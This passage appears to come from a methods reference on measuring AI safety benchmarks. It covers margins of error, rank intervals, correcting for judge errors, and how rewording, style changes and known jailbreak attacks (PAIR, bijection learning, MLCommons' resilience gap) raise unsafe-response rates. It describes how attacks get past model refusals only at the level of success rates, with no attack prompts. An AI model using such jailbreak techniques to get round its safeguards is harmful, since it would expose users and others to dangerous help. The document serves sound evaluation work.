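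The calculation is even simpler when a model gives no unsafe answers. If the true rate is r, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true rate, which is known as the rule of three. A model with no failures in 300 prompts could still have a true rate of about 1%, and one with no failures in 100 prompts could have a rate of 3%. The Wilson interval gives slightly higher limits (1.3% for 300 prompts) because it is two-sided. Publishers should print one of these two limits beside every reported rate of zero.

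Safety benchmarks are often too small for the comparisons that people make with them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that common sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers often use fewer, in one case 40. For 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts, they calculate a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Wilson's formula would give almost the same interval, 42.1% to 57.9%, so the choice between reasonable formulas matters much less than the number of prompts.

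### Comparing two models

Now suppose model A gives 6 unsafe answers to 300 prompts and model B gives 12. B's rate is twice A's, which sounds like a clear win for A. The difference is 2.0 points, and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 300 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300) = 2.7 points

The true difference could therefore be anything from 4.7 points in A's favour to 0.7 points in B's, so the test doesn't show which model is safer.

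A publisher can work out beforehand how many prompts it would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2% and 4%, the number per model is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

Here 1.96 sets the confidence level and 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call power. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, so a benchmark with 300 prompts can't be expected to distinguish models that are one or two points apart.

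Two models can differ at the 95% level even when their intervals overlap, so readers are too strict when they treat an overlap as a tie, as they often do. If B had given 18 unsafe answers, its Wilson interval would run from 3.8% to 9.3% and overlap A's, which ends at 4.3%. But the difference would be 4.0 points with a margin of 3.1, so A would be safer at the 95% level. Publishers should print the margin for the difference, at least between neighbours in the table.

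The calculation above also assumes that A and B answered separate sets of prompts. Usually they answer the same ones, so the tester can learn more from a paired comparison, which ignores prompts on which the models did equally well. Suppose A failed on 6 prompts, and B failed on those 6 and 6 others. Their results differ on 6 prompts, and A did better on all of them. If the models were equally safe, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (½)⁶, or 3%, so A is probably safer after all.

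But if the 6 and the 12 were entirely different prompts, the models disagreed on 18 prompts, and A did better on 12 of them. Two equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven 24% of the time. Only the first case gives good evidence of a difference, but readers can't tell the two cases apart from the published rates, which are 6 and 12 out of 300 in both. A publisher should therefore release the result for each prompt or, if the prompts are private, the number of prompts on which each pair of models disagreed.

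Similar prompts cause the opposite problem. A tester may write 60 basic requests, make five variants of each, and calculate margins as though the 300 prompts were independent. If a model that fails on one variant tends to fail on the others, the data contain less information than 300 independent prompts would. To estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of variants and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five variants and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 prompts provide as much information as 100 independent ones, and the textbook margin for 6 unsafe answers in 300 grows from 1.6 points to 2.7.

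The same applies to repeated runs. Monteuuis and colleagues ran their attacks with five random seeds and counted every combination of prompt and seed as a separate trial in their Wilson intervals. If success depends mostly on the prompt, those intervals could be up to √5 (about 2.2) times too narrow. A simple fix is to average the results for each basic request and calculate the margin from those averages.

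### From scores to a range of places

A ranking needs a margin of error for each model's place as well as for its score. The margin for a place is called a rank interval, and it is the range of places the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. To find it, the publisher tests whether each pair of models differs significantly. A model's best place is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst place is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

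Some of those comparisons can look significant by luck. Five models make ten pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among ten independent comparisons is 40%. The real figure is somewhat lower because each model appears in four pairs, so the comparisons aren't independent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With ten pairs, a difference has to exceed 2.81 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as significant.

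Here is the result for five invented models with 300 prompts each, without pairing:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Rate | Places without correction | Places with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2% | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| B | 12 | 4% | 1–2 | 1–4 |
| C | 24 | 8% | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| D | 27 | 9% | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| E | 60 | 20% | 5 | 5 |

After the correction, B is significantly better than only E. B could rank as high as first or as low as fourth, even though its rate is half of C's. A reader can rely on little in the ranking except that E is last and A is in the top two.

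The correction becomes severe on long leaderboards. Thirty models make 435 pairs, so a difference must exceed about 3.9 standard errors to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects somewhat more real differences, because it applies the strictest threshold only to the clearest difference and relaxes it step by step for the rest. A reader who chose just two models to compare before seeing the results doesn't need the correction for all 435 pairs, so a publisher can print the corrected ranks and also let readers look up individual pairs.

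Statisticians have long attached ranges like these to league tables of schools and hospitals, where a few pupils or patients can move an institution many places. Those tables have the same pattern as the invented one above, with a few institutions clearly at the top or bottom and a large middle group that nobody can put in order.

Rank intervals based on prompts don't cover every reason a ranking might change. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which work through a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. The paper scored reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of specific model-scaffold combinations scored at least 0.94, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84 because some models did better with one scaffold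 than with another.

Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because most of the uncertainty came from testing only a few scaffolds. Their benchmarks measure ability, but safety testers face the same problem when a model behaves differently with different system instructions or filters. A rank interval calculated from one setup applies only to that setup, and the publisher should label the interval with the setup used.

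### How much the judge's instructions change the order

All of these margins are calculated as if the judge's marks were correct. A judge can make random mistakes, so that it may mark the same answer differently on another day, or systematic mistakes, which it repeats every time. Larsen found random mistakes when Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer to a request five times. The judge's labels were inconsistent for nine of these 154 requests. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes most of this variation, and in the tests by Monteuuis and colleagues it removed all of it. Neither this setting nor adding more prompts corrects systematic mistakes.

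Zhang had one judge mark the same answers under twelve versions of its instructions. The judge ran at temperature zero, so the changes in score came from the instructions. To measure how much the order changed, Zhang used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings have a tau of −1.

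Zhang's six models make 15 pairs. If two rankings disagree about one pair, tau is (14 − 1) ÷ 15, or 0.87. Across the twelve versions of the instructions, the average tau was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96, so two versions typically disagreed about roughly one pair of models.

The disagreements were concentrated in some pairs of models, though, so a high average agreement is of little help to a buyer choosing between two mid-ranked models. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the twelve versions disagreed about a pair. They disagreed about GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 83.6% of the resamples, about Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.9%, and about GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 in 55.8%. For more than half of the 15 pairs, the figure was at most 1%.

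Those percentages are high partly because one version out of twelve with a different result is enough to count. In the original results, Sonnet 4.6 had a lower unsafe-response rate than GLM-5 under nine versions, a higher rate under two, and the same rate under one. This is some evidence that Sonnet 4.6 did better, but a publisher who used one of the other three versions would have reported a tie or the opposite order. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the answers, including its own.

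Most of the sensitivity came from the 100 requests about copyright, where the unsafe-response rate changed by 39.6 points between the strictest and the most lenient version. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't change at all. Copyright makes up a quarter of the 400 requests, so it alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. Larsen also found that copyright requests were by far the least stable between runs. Judges and models both seem to lack a consistent standard for whether quoting or paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. A publisher could report copyright separately, or at least show whether the order of the models changes without it.

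Changing the judge model may matter even more. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the twelve versions among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74, equivalent to disagreement about two pairs in 15. Because the judge and the instructions changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The order can also depend on how the publisher counts ambiguous answers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* compares counting methods for 16 small models that two judges marked. On HarmBench, changing the method moved each model by an average of 7.4 places with GPT-4o as the judge and 4.5 with Llama 3.1 405B. On SimpleSafetyTests, the average was about one place with either judge.

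GPT-4o marked 55% of the HarmBench answers as ambiguous, but only 6% of those on SimpleSafetyTests. Small models often produce muddled or irrelevant text that a judge can't classify. The study found much less ambiguity in larger models, so ambiguous answers should have less effect on a ranking of frontier models. The publisher can easily check this by recalculating the ranking with ambiguous answers counted as safe and then as unsafe.

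The study proposes multiplying each model's average safety score by the share of its answers that were not ambiguous. But a model that produces only gibberish would then score zero, the same as a model that helps with every harmful request. Printing the share of ambiguous answers in its own column avoids this problem and gives readers more information.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

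If people mark a sample of the answers, the publisher can estimate two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that the judge marks unsafe, and the false-negative rate is the share of unsafe answers that it misses. The observed unsafe-response rate includes the unsafe answers that the judge catches and the safe ones that it wrongly flags:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

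Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

The earlier example of two systems with measured rates of 46% and 60% shows how the correction works. For the first system, the judge wrongly flagged 8 of 50 safe answers (16%) and missed 12 of 50 unsafe ones (24%), so the corrected rate is (46 − 16) ÷ (100 − 24 − 16), or 50%. For the second, it wrongly flagged 30% of safe answers and missed 10% of unsafe ones, so the corrected rate is (60 − 30) ÷ (100 − 10 − 30), also 50%. The correction removes the 14-point difference caused by the judge's errors, but only because it uses separate error rates for each system. Using the same pair of rates for both would have left a false difference.

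Two organisations have published the error rates that this correction needs. Neither published the corrected figures below, which are this reference's own arithmetic.

The first is FAR.AI, which counts an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked FAR.AI's automated judge against human labels for 600 answers and found a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%. At those rates, an attack would need a true success rate of (75 − 2.3) ÷ (100 − 23.6 − 2.3), or about 98%, to score 75%. An attack that really worked on 75% of requests would score only about 58% and wouldn't count. FAR.AI's bar would therefore be much harder to reach than it looks, and its count of universal jailbreaks would be too low.

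The 98% figure is fragile, however. The 95% interval for the false-negative rate runs from 18.7% to 29.3%. The lower end implies a true rate of 92%, and the upper end implies 106%, which is impossible. In biology, the judge missed a third of the unsafe answers in the sample. If it always missed that share, even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average and would usually fall short of the bar. Yet FAR.AI recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, which suggests that the judge missed fewer answers when the attack was strong.

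How FAR.AI chose the answers adds to the doubt. For the two weaker models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it picked about as many answers that the judge had flagged as answers that it had passed. Of the 194 flagged answers, 188 were truly unsafe, and so were 58 of the 206 passed answers. If those proportions also held for an attack with an observed rate of 75%, the true rate would be 0.75 × 188/194 + 0.25 × 58/206, or about 80%. The same human labels therefore support either 98% or 80%, depending on which proportions carry over to stronger attacks. Only human labels on answers from attacks near the 75% bar could settle which proportions apply.

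Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors don't affect the comparison between models. Their evidence is limited because they checked the judge on four models, and only one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is among the four that lead the current ranking. The 200 sampled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no confirmed jailbreaks, so a false-negative rate can't be calculated for either. They re-examined only the answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, which lowered the false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6% but couldn't reveal cases where both were wrong. Still, some models had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and others had none, and only very uneven judging could create a gap that large.

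The second organisation is MLCommons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that its judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. In the full test, the judge marked 18.65% of answers to attack prompts as unsafe. Correcting for the judge's errors gives (18.65 − 37.9) ÷ (100 − 16.4 − 37.9), or about −42%.

A negative rate is impossible, so the error rates from the validation set cannot have held in the full run. More simply, a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would flag at least that share of all answers, even if every model behaved perfectly. If the judge also missed 16.4% of unsafe answers in the full run, its false-positive rate there can't have been above 18.65%, less than half the published 37.9%.

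The validation set differed from the full test. Its 859 answers came from only 15 harmful requests, compared with 264 in the full test, and it lacked two of the attacks. Because the answers are clustered, they contain much less information than 859 unrelated answers would. Nine people marked the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability score of 0.88, but each remaining answer had only one marker. The 15 requests may also have happened to produce many borderline answers. The published figures don't show whether they did, so nobody can use them to correct the benchmark's scores.

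Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates are above their target and that readers shouldn't treat the unsafe-response rates as precise. They expect the grades to be more reliable, because MLCommons compares each system with a reference system marked by the same judge. But shared errors don't cancel in a ratio. Suppose the true rate is 2% for the reference system and 8% for another system. The ratio is 4, so the second system should be graded "Poor". If the judge wrongly flags 10% of safe answers and misses 16.4% of unsafe ones for both systems, the observed rates are 11.5% and 15.9%, so the ratio falls to 1.4 and the second system is graded "Good".

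FAR.AI and MLCommons deserve credit for publishing their error rates, because outsiders could not have found these problems otherwise. Their figures also show that a publisher should disclose the four counts behind the rates (unsafe answers caught and missed, safe answers passed and wrongly flagged) for each model separately. It should also explain how it chose the answers, how many different requests they came from and how many people marked each one. Most importantly, it should take the answers from the run it is publishing, because a judge's error rates on one set of prompts may not apply to another.

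Checking the judge needn't take much work. Suppose the judge flags 12 of model B's 300 answers. People check all 12, plus 100 chosen at random from the other 288. They confirm that 9 of the flagged answers are unsafe and find 1 unsafe answer among the 100, which makes 10. If 1% of the 188 unchecked answers are also unsafe, the total is about 12, or 4% of all answers. The Wilson interval for 1 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the true total could be from about 10 to 20. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from answers that the judge passed, so after checking the flagged answers, people should use any remaining time to check more of the passed ones.

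## Testing and reporting sensitivity to rewording and known attacks

Checking the judge makes a score more accurate, but the score applies only to the wording the tester used. A paired test shows how much the wording matters. The tester sends each request in its original form and in an altered version that asks for the same thing, has the same judge mark both answers, and reports the change in score.

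Suppose model B gives 12 unsafe answers to 300 plain requests (4%) and 24 to the reworded versions (8%). If 15 requests went from safe to unsafe and 3 went the other way, the 95% margin for the 4-point rise is

1.96 × √(15 + 3 − (15 − 3)² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 = 2.7 percentage points

Treating the two sets as unrelated would widen the margin to 3.8 points. The publisher should report the number of changes in each direction, because the same 4-point rise could come from 24 new failures and 12 that disappeared. In that case, which requests fail would depend almost entirely on wording.

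Sending the plain version twice shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

Alterations to a test prompt range from neutral paraphrases to changes of style to templates that people have already used to attack models. The more a version differs from the original, the more evidence readers need that it still makes the same request.

### Neutral paraphrases

Suppose a tester writes five wordings of the same 300 requests and gets unsafe-response rates of 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 9%. The mean, 5%, estimates the risk when a user chooses one of these wordings by chance. The spread, from 3% to 9%, shows how far the publisher could have moved the score by choosing a different wording.

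"Worst of five" can mean the unsafe-answer rate for the worst single wording, which is 9%, or the share of requests that get an unsafe answer to at least one of their five wordings, which might be 14%. The second figure describes the risk from a person who keeps rephrasing until something works. It also rises with the number of wordings, even if wording has no effect, because each attempt is another chance to fail. A publisher should therefore use the same number of wordings for every model and state that number. Sending the plain wording five times would show how much of the 14% comes from repetition.

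Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks that measure ability rather than safety, and on five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. On average, models changed their answer at least once across the six versions for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions, 5 scored about the same and 1 scored higher.

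The order of the models hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. But a tau of 0.9 would still allow about 28 of the 561 pairs among the 34 models to swap. The models' average scores also ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart to swap. The top four averaged 87%, 86%, 85% and 84%, and a ranking of frontier models is more like those four than like the full list. When Zhou and colleagues reworded harmful requests, places changed among only five models. A publisher should recalculate its ranking with each wording and list the pairs that swap.

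A model can also be consistent without being accurate or safe. Six of the 34 models scored about 24%, roughly what guessing would score, and their nearly identical scores suggest that they always picked the same option. Rewording can't change such a model's answers. Lunardi and colleagues found that among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together. Similarly, a chatbot that helps with every harmful request would show no sensitivity to wording, so the change caused by rewording is informative only alongside the rate for the original requests.

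Lunardi and colleagues had only indirect evidence that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. Models gave more distinct answers as the researchers added paraphrases, whatever the order, but adding paraphrases, even bad ones, can never reduce the number of distinct answers. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, but it would also match if both had lost the same details. The researchers plan to add manual checks.

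Safety testers can check whether rewording a request changed its meaning by having two people who haven't seen the models' answers compare each original with its reworded version. They decide whether a full answer to one would also answer the other, and whether one asks for something more harmful. "How do people usually lock their sheds?" is milder than the original question about getting into a neighbour's shed, and would lower the unsafe-response rate. "Give me a step-by-step plan for getting into my neighbour's shed" asks for more detail and might raise it. The publisher should report how many pairs passed and calculate the change in the unsafe-response rate with and without the pairs that failed.

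### Changes of style

A model may have learned to refuse requests that look dangerous without learning to recognise the same requests in an unfamiliar style. In April 2026, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues) tested this with harmful tasks from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. An AI model rewrote the tasks in five unfamiliar styles, and the researchers sent them to 31 models. The attack success rate rose from 3.84% on the original tasks to 55.75% on the rewritten ones.

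The paper also gives a rate of 55.14% for the rewritten tasks alone. Including the originals should have lowered that rate, but the rate with them included is higher, so the two figures must come from slightly different counts. The discrepancy is tiny compared with a rise of more than 50 points.

The choice of style mattered much more. The weakest style succeeded 37% of the time and the strongest 65%, so a tester who used only one style could have reported a rise as small as 33 percentage points or as large as 61.

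Restyling may also have changed the order of developers. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.7% of the rewritten tasks, 14 points more than on the originals. MiniMax's models gave unsafe answers to 29.2%, a rise of 28.9 points. Subtracting the rises gives original rates of about 2.7% for Anthropic and 0.3% for MiniMax. MiniMax's small lead on the original tasks could be chance, but a ranking based on those tasks would not have shown Anthropic's 12-point lead on the rewritten ones.

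Galisai and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve each task's harmful goal, but their main text describes no separate check that it did. Someone who hasn't seen the original could write down what the restyled prompt is asking for, and a second person could compare that description with the original. If some rewritten tasks had lost their harmful goal, the true sensitivity to style could be higher than the study found. But the rewritten prompts also specified what kind of answer to produce, which may have drawn out more detail than the plain requests did. Adding an equally explicit instruction to the plain requests would help separate the effect of style from the effect of that instruction.

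The judge can also create a false change if it makes more mistakes on one set of answers than the other. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers to plain requests and 15% of safe answers to restyled ones. A model that always answered safely would appear to get 13 points worse. That error could account for nearly all of Anthropic's rise, but only a small part of Moonshot AI's 72.5-point rise, the largest in the study. Galisai and colleagues used three AI judges and sent people only the answers that the judges couldn't settle. A publisher should have people check a random sample of answers from each set.

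Some of the failures may also be less serious than others. Election advice had the highest attack success rate of any category, 69%. AILuminate's rules allow a model to give detailed election advice if it adds a disclaimer, so some of these answers may have failed only because they lacked one. But the rate for non-violent crime was nearly as high, at 66%, so missing disclaimers can't explain the overall result.

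### Known attacks and their settings

A known attack usually has settings that the tester must choose, such as which of several templates to use. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue that reporting one setting doesn't show how typical its result is or which requests would have succeeded under other settings. They ran two published attacks, both of which require the tester to choose settings, on small open models with 100 HarmBench requests. PAIR revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, and bijection learning puts the request in a code.

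For each model, the researchers calculated the average attack success rate across settings, the highest rate in any single setting, and union coverage, which is the share of requests for which an attack succeeded in at least one setting.

| Attack | Model | Settings tested | Average | Best setting | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
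| Bijection learning | Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

A developer who tested Llama with only the best setting would find 17 vulnerable requests out of 100 and miss 26 more. The choice of attack also changed the order of the models. PAIR succeeded more often against Qwen than against Mistral at all nine settings, while bijection learning did much better against Mistral.

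To show whether a headline result is typical, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose the variant sensitivity measure:

(best success rate − average success rate) ÷ best success rate

A value of 0 means that every setting works equally well, and a value near 1 means that only a few work. For example, an attack with a best success rate of 80% and a value of 0.8 looks stronger than one with a best rate of 50% and a value of 0.2. But the first attack's average success rate is only 16%, compared with 40% for the second.

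The success rate of the most effective setting is useful because attackers will favor that setting, and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal would keep reporting it. But attackers can try more than one setting, and the best rate leaves out requests that only other settings can break. Some papers already report several settings, but usually without listing which requests each one broke, so readers can't calculate the union. Reporting this takes little extra work because the tester already has the answers.

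The average is harder to defend because it depends on which settings the tester includes. In the bijection test on Mistral, the attack succeeded an average of 66% of the time with one group of six settings and 6% with the other 30. The variant sensitivity measure is 0.80 across all 36 settings but 0.19 across those six. Adding settings that don't work makes an attack look less reliable without making the model safer. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ask testers to list the settings, and a publisher should also explain why it chose them.

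Union coverage has the opposite problem, because it can only rise as the tester adds settings. Some of the rise may come from having more attempts. With one round of PAIR, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests to Mistral. Three independent attempts with those success rates would break 49% of requests, and the actual union was 48%. Running one template three times would show whether the rise came from the variety of templates or just the number of attempts.

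Because of the cost, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal didn't test frontier models, so their percentages are weak evidence about current products. A publisher of a safety ranking can still use their measures by running the same list of attacks on every model and printing each model's average, lowest and highest rates, and union coverage. If two models have the same average but one has much higher union coverage, an attacker who tries every attack will succeed more often against that model.

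### MLCommons' resilience gap

MLCommons uses the paired test in its Jailbreak Benchmark. The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap, which is the rate of safe responses to plain prompts minus the rate under attack. A model that answers 90% of plain prompts safely and 75% of attacked ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues introduced version 0.5 in October 2025. They sent 1,200 AILuminate prompts to 39 open-weight models, whose names they withheld, and then applied each attack to each prompt. Under attack, the average safe-response rate fell 19.8 points, from 79.9% to 60.1%, and every model did worse. They also suggest counting answers that change in either direction, since an attack can turn an unsafe answer into a safe one.

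Version 1.0, which Maple and colleagues describe in their October 2026 report for MLCommons, covers eight named open-weight models. It starts from 264 seed prompts (the original requests), 24 for each of 11 hazards. To select these, MLCommons first ran about 12,000 practice prompts through 12 models and kept those that drew unsafe answers from at least two. It ranked these by how many models had answered safely and kept the top 75 for each hazard. Two people then chose 24 of the 75, favouring short, clear requests that would work with different attacks.

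This method finds requests that most models refuse but some don't, so the attacks have refusals to overturn. The results therefore describe these particular requests rather than each hazard as a whole. Each model received roughly 2,900 attacked prompts, all from the same 264 seeds. Ghosh and colleagues warn against inflating the number of prompts in this way and recommend stating how many original requests a benchmark contains.

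Across the eight models, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points:

| Hazard | Gap in points | Unsafe on plain prompts | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
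| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The hazards that models refused most reliably had the largest gaps. This is mainly because the rates under attack were similar for every hazard, between 15% and 23%, so the rates that started lowest rose most. Maple and colleagues explain that the reliably refused hazards gave the attacks the most refusals to bypass. They add that hazards with high starting rates have less room to rise, but this can't explain much, since a rate of 20% could still rise by 80 points.

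The rates may be similar because the attacks made all the requests about equally hard to recognise. Or the judge, which has high error rates, may have wrongly flagged a similar share of unusual-looking answers for every hazard. If people marked a sample of answers to attacked prompts from several hazards, MLCommons could tell how much each explanation contributed.

Version 0.5 had much the same pattern with different hazards. Hate had the lowest unsafe-response rate on plain prompts (11%) and the largest gap (26 points), while sexual content had the highest rate (41%) and the smallest gap (6 points). Violent crime had the third-highest rate of the 12 hazards in version 0.5 but the lowest in version 1.0, so its large gap in version 1.0 probably comes from its low rate on plain prompts rather than from anything specific to violent crime. That low rate is also based on only three unsafe answers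 out of 192 (eight models each answered 24 prompts).

Violent crime had the largest gap between unsafe-response rates with and without an attack, but its rate under attack was the third lowest of the 11 hazards. A reader who saw only the gaps might wrongly conclude that attackers can get help with violent crime most easily. Other publishers should therefore print both rates for each hazard, as MLCommons does.

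The average over attacks also doesn't show how much success rates vary or how often at least one attack would work. Attacks that used role-play or templates succeeded 35.7% of the time and those that put requests in a structured format 32.8%, while four other categories were between 12.0% and 14.9%. If an attacker tried all 11 attacks, at least one would work at least 35.7% of the time. That figure would be about 90% if the attacks succeeded independently, each with an 18.65% chance. The true figure is probably well below 90%, because attacks succeed much more easily on some models and requests than on others. MLCommons could calculate it from its existing results.

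### Models that seem safer under attack

Three models in version 1.0 had negative gaps: Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. GPT-OSS 120B had a positive gap of 3.3 points. Each model's plain rate comes from 264 answers, so a rate of 11% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Gaps this small could therefore be due to chance.

A model can also have a negative average gap and still be vulnerable to some attacks. Suppose its unsafe-response rate is 10% on plain prompts, 30% under each of two attacks and 4% under each of nine others. The average under attack is 8.7%, for a gap of −1.3 points, but either of the two successful attacks triples the rate.

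Maple and colleagues list several other possible causes and say that their results can't distinguish between them. As with Phare, a tester could learn more by sending harmless requests with the same attacks:

| Cause of the low rate under attack | Response to an attacked harmful request | Response to an attacked harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the harmful goal | Refuses | Helps |
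| The model refuses anything that looks like an attack | Refuses | Refuses |
| The model can't understand the altered text | Gives an irrelevant answer | Gives an irrelevant answer |
| The judge misses coded or unusual unsafe answers | Helps, but the judge marks it safe | Helps |

Only a model that recognises the harmful goal is likely to resist an attack it hasn't seen before. Refusing anything that looks like an attack is still useful. Maple and colleagues expect more developers to train models to do this, since few ordinary users write such prompts. A model that can't understand the text gives the least protection. Giskard saw such failures among weaker models in Phare, and Ghosh and colleagues saw them in a pilot test with images, where some open models appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the request.

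The choice of attack settings may also have helped some models. MLCommons tried different settings on about 15 requests and three models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B) and kept those that succeeded most often. Other settings might have worked better on Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, had the largest rise of any developer in Galisai and colleagues' study, yet Kimi K2.6 had a negative gap here. The two studies may have tested different model versions, but they also used different attacks, and a good result against one set of attacks doesn't guarantee a good result against another.

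The settings probably disadvantaged Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also one of the eight ranked models. Worse, one attack used the same model to write its prompts. Maple and colleagues discovered this after running the test and kept both the model and the attack. They calculate that dropping the attack would lower Qwen's unsafe-response rate by at most one-tenth of its safe-response rate under attack. For example, if Qwen had answered 70% of attacked prompts safely, its unsafe-response rate could fall from 30% to no lower than 23%. They say removing the attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade, but it could still change a close comparison with another model.

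### Why the two versions can't show progress

The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. Almost every part of the test changed between the two versions, so the drop is not good evidence of a year of progress.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Original requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Hazards | 12 | 11 |
| Attacks in the results | 19 | 11 |
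| Judge | One AI model | Several AI models working in stages |
| Unsafe on plain prompts | 20.1% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe under attack | 39.9% | 18.65% |

The mix of models alone could explain most of the fall. Version 1.0's three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the result from version 0.5. Since the average across all eight models was 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. If each group kept its average, a panel of six small models and two large ones would have an average gap of around 16 points.

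The mix of attacks matters in the same way. Goel and colleagues found that a few attacks in version 0.5 had large effects and the weakest had almost none, although each counted equally. If ten attacks each lower a model's safe-response rate by 30 points, adding ten that have no effect halves the average gap to 15 points, even though the model is the same.

Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as improved safety. MLCommons could measure progress by running some of the same models on both versions. If the old models' gaps also fell from about 20 points to 8, the new test would be easier. If they stayed at about 20 while newer models had smaller gaps, the newer models would probably be more resistant to these attacks. For the main AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons already requires anyone who publishes a result to state the version and label results from retired versions as obsolete.

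### Grades that move with the reference model

MLCommons also converts unsafe-response rates into grades by comparing each model with a reference. In the first version of AILuminate, the reference score was the second-best score among open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues expect this score to improve over time, so that models will have to be safer to earn the same grade.

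A moving standard encourages developers to keep improving, but it makes grades from different years hard to compare. Here is what could happen to one product's grade from one release to the next:

| | Reference model's unsafe rate | Product's unsafe rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 16% | 16% | 1.0 | Good |
| Both improve | 8% | 8% | 1.0 | Good |
| Both get worse | 24% | 32% | 1.3 | Good |
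| Only the reference improves | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | Fair |

The product keeps its "Good" grade when its unsafe-response rate halves or doubles, yet loses it when its behaviour hasn't changed. Even with a fixed reference of 16%, "Good" covers every rate from just above 8% to just below 24%, so a model could cut its unsafe answers by more than half without improving its grade.

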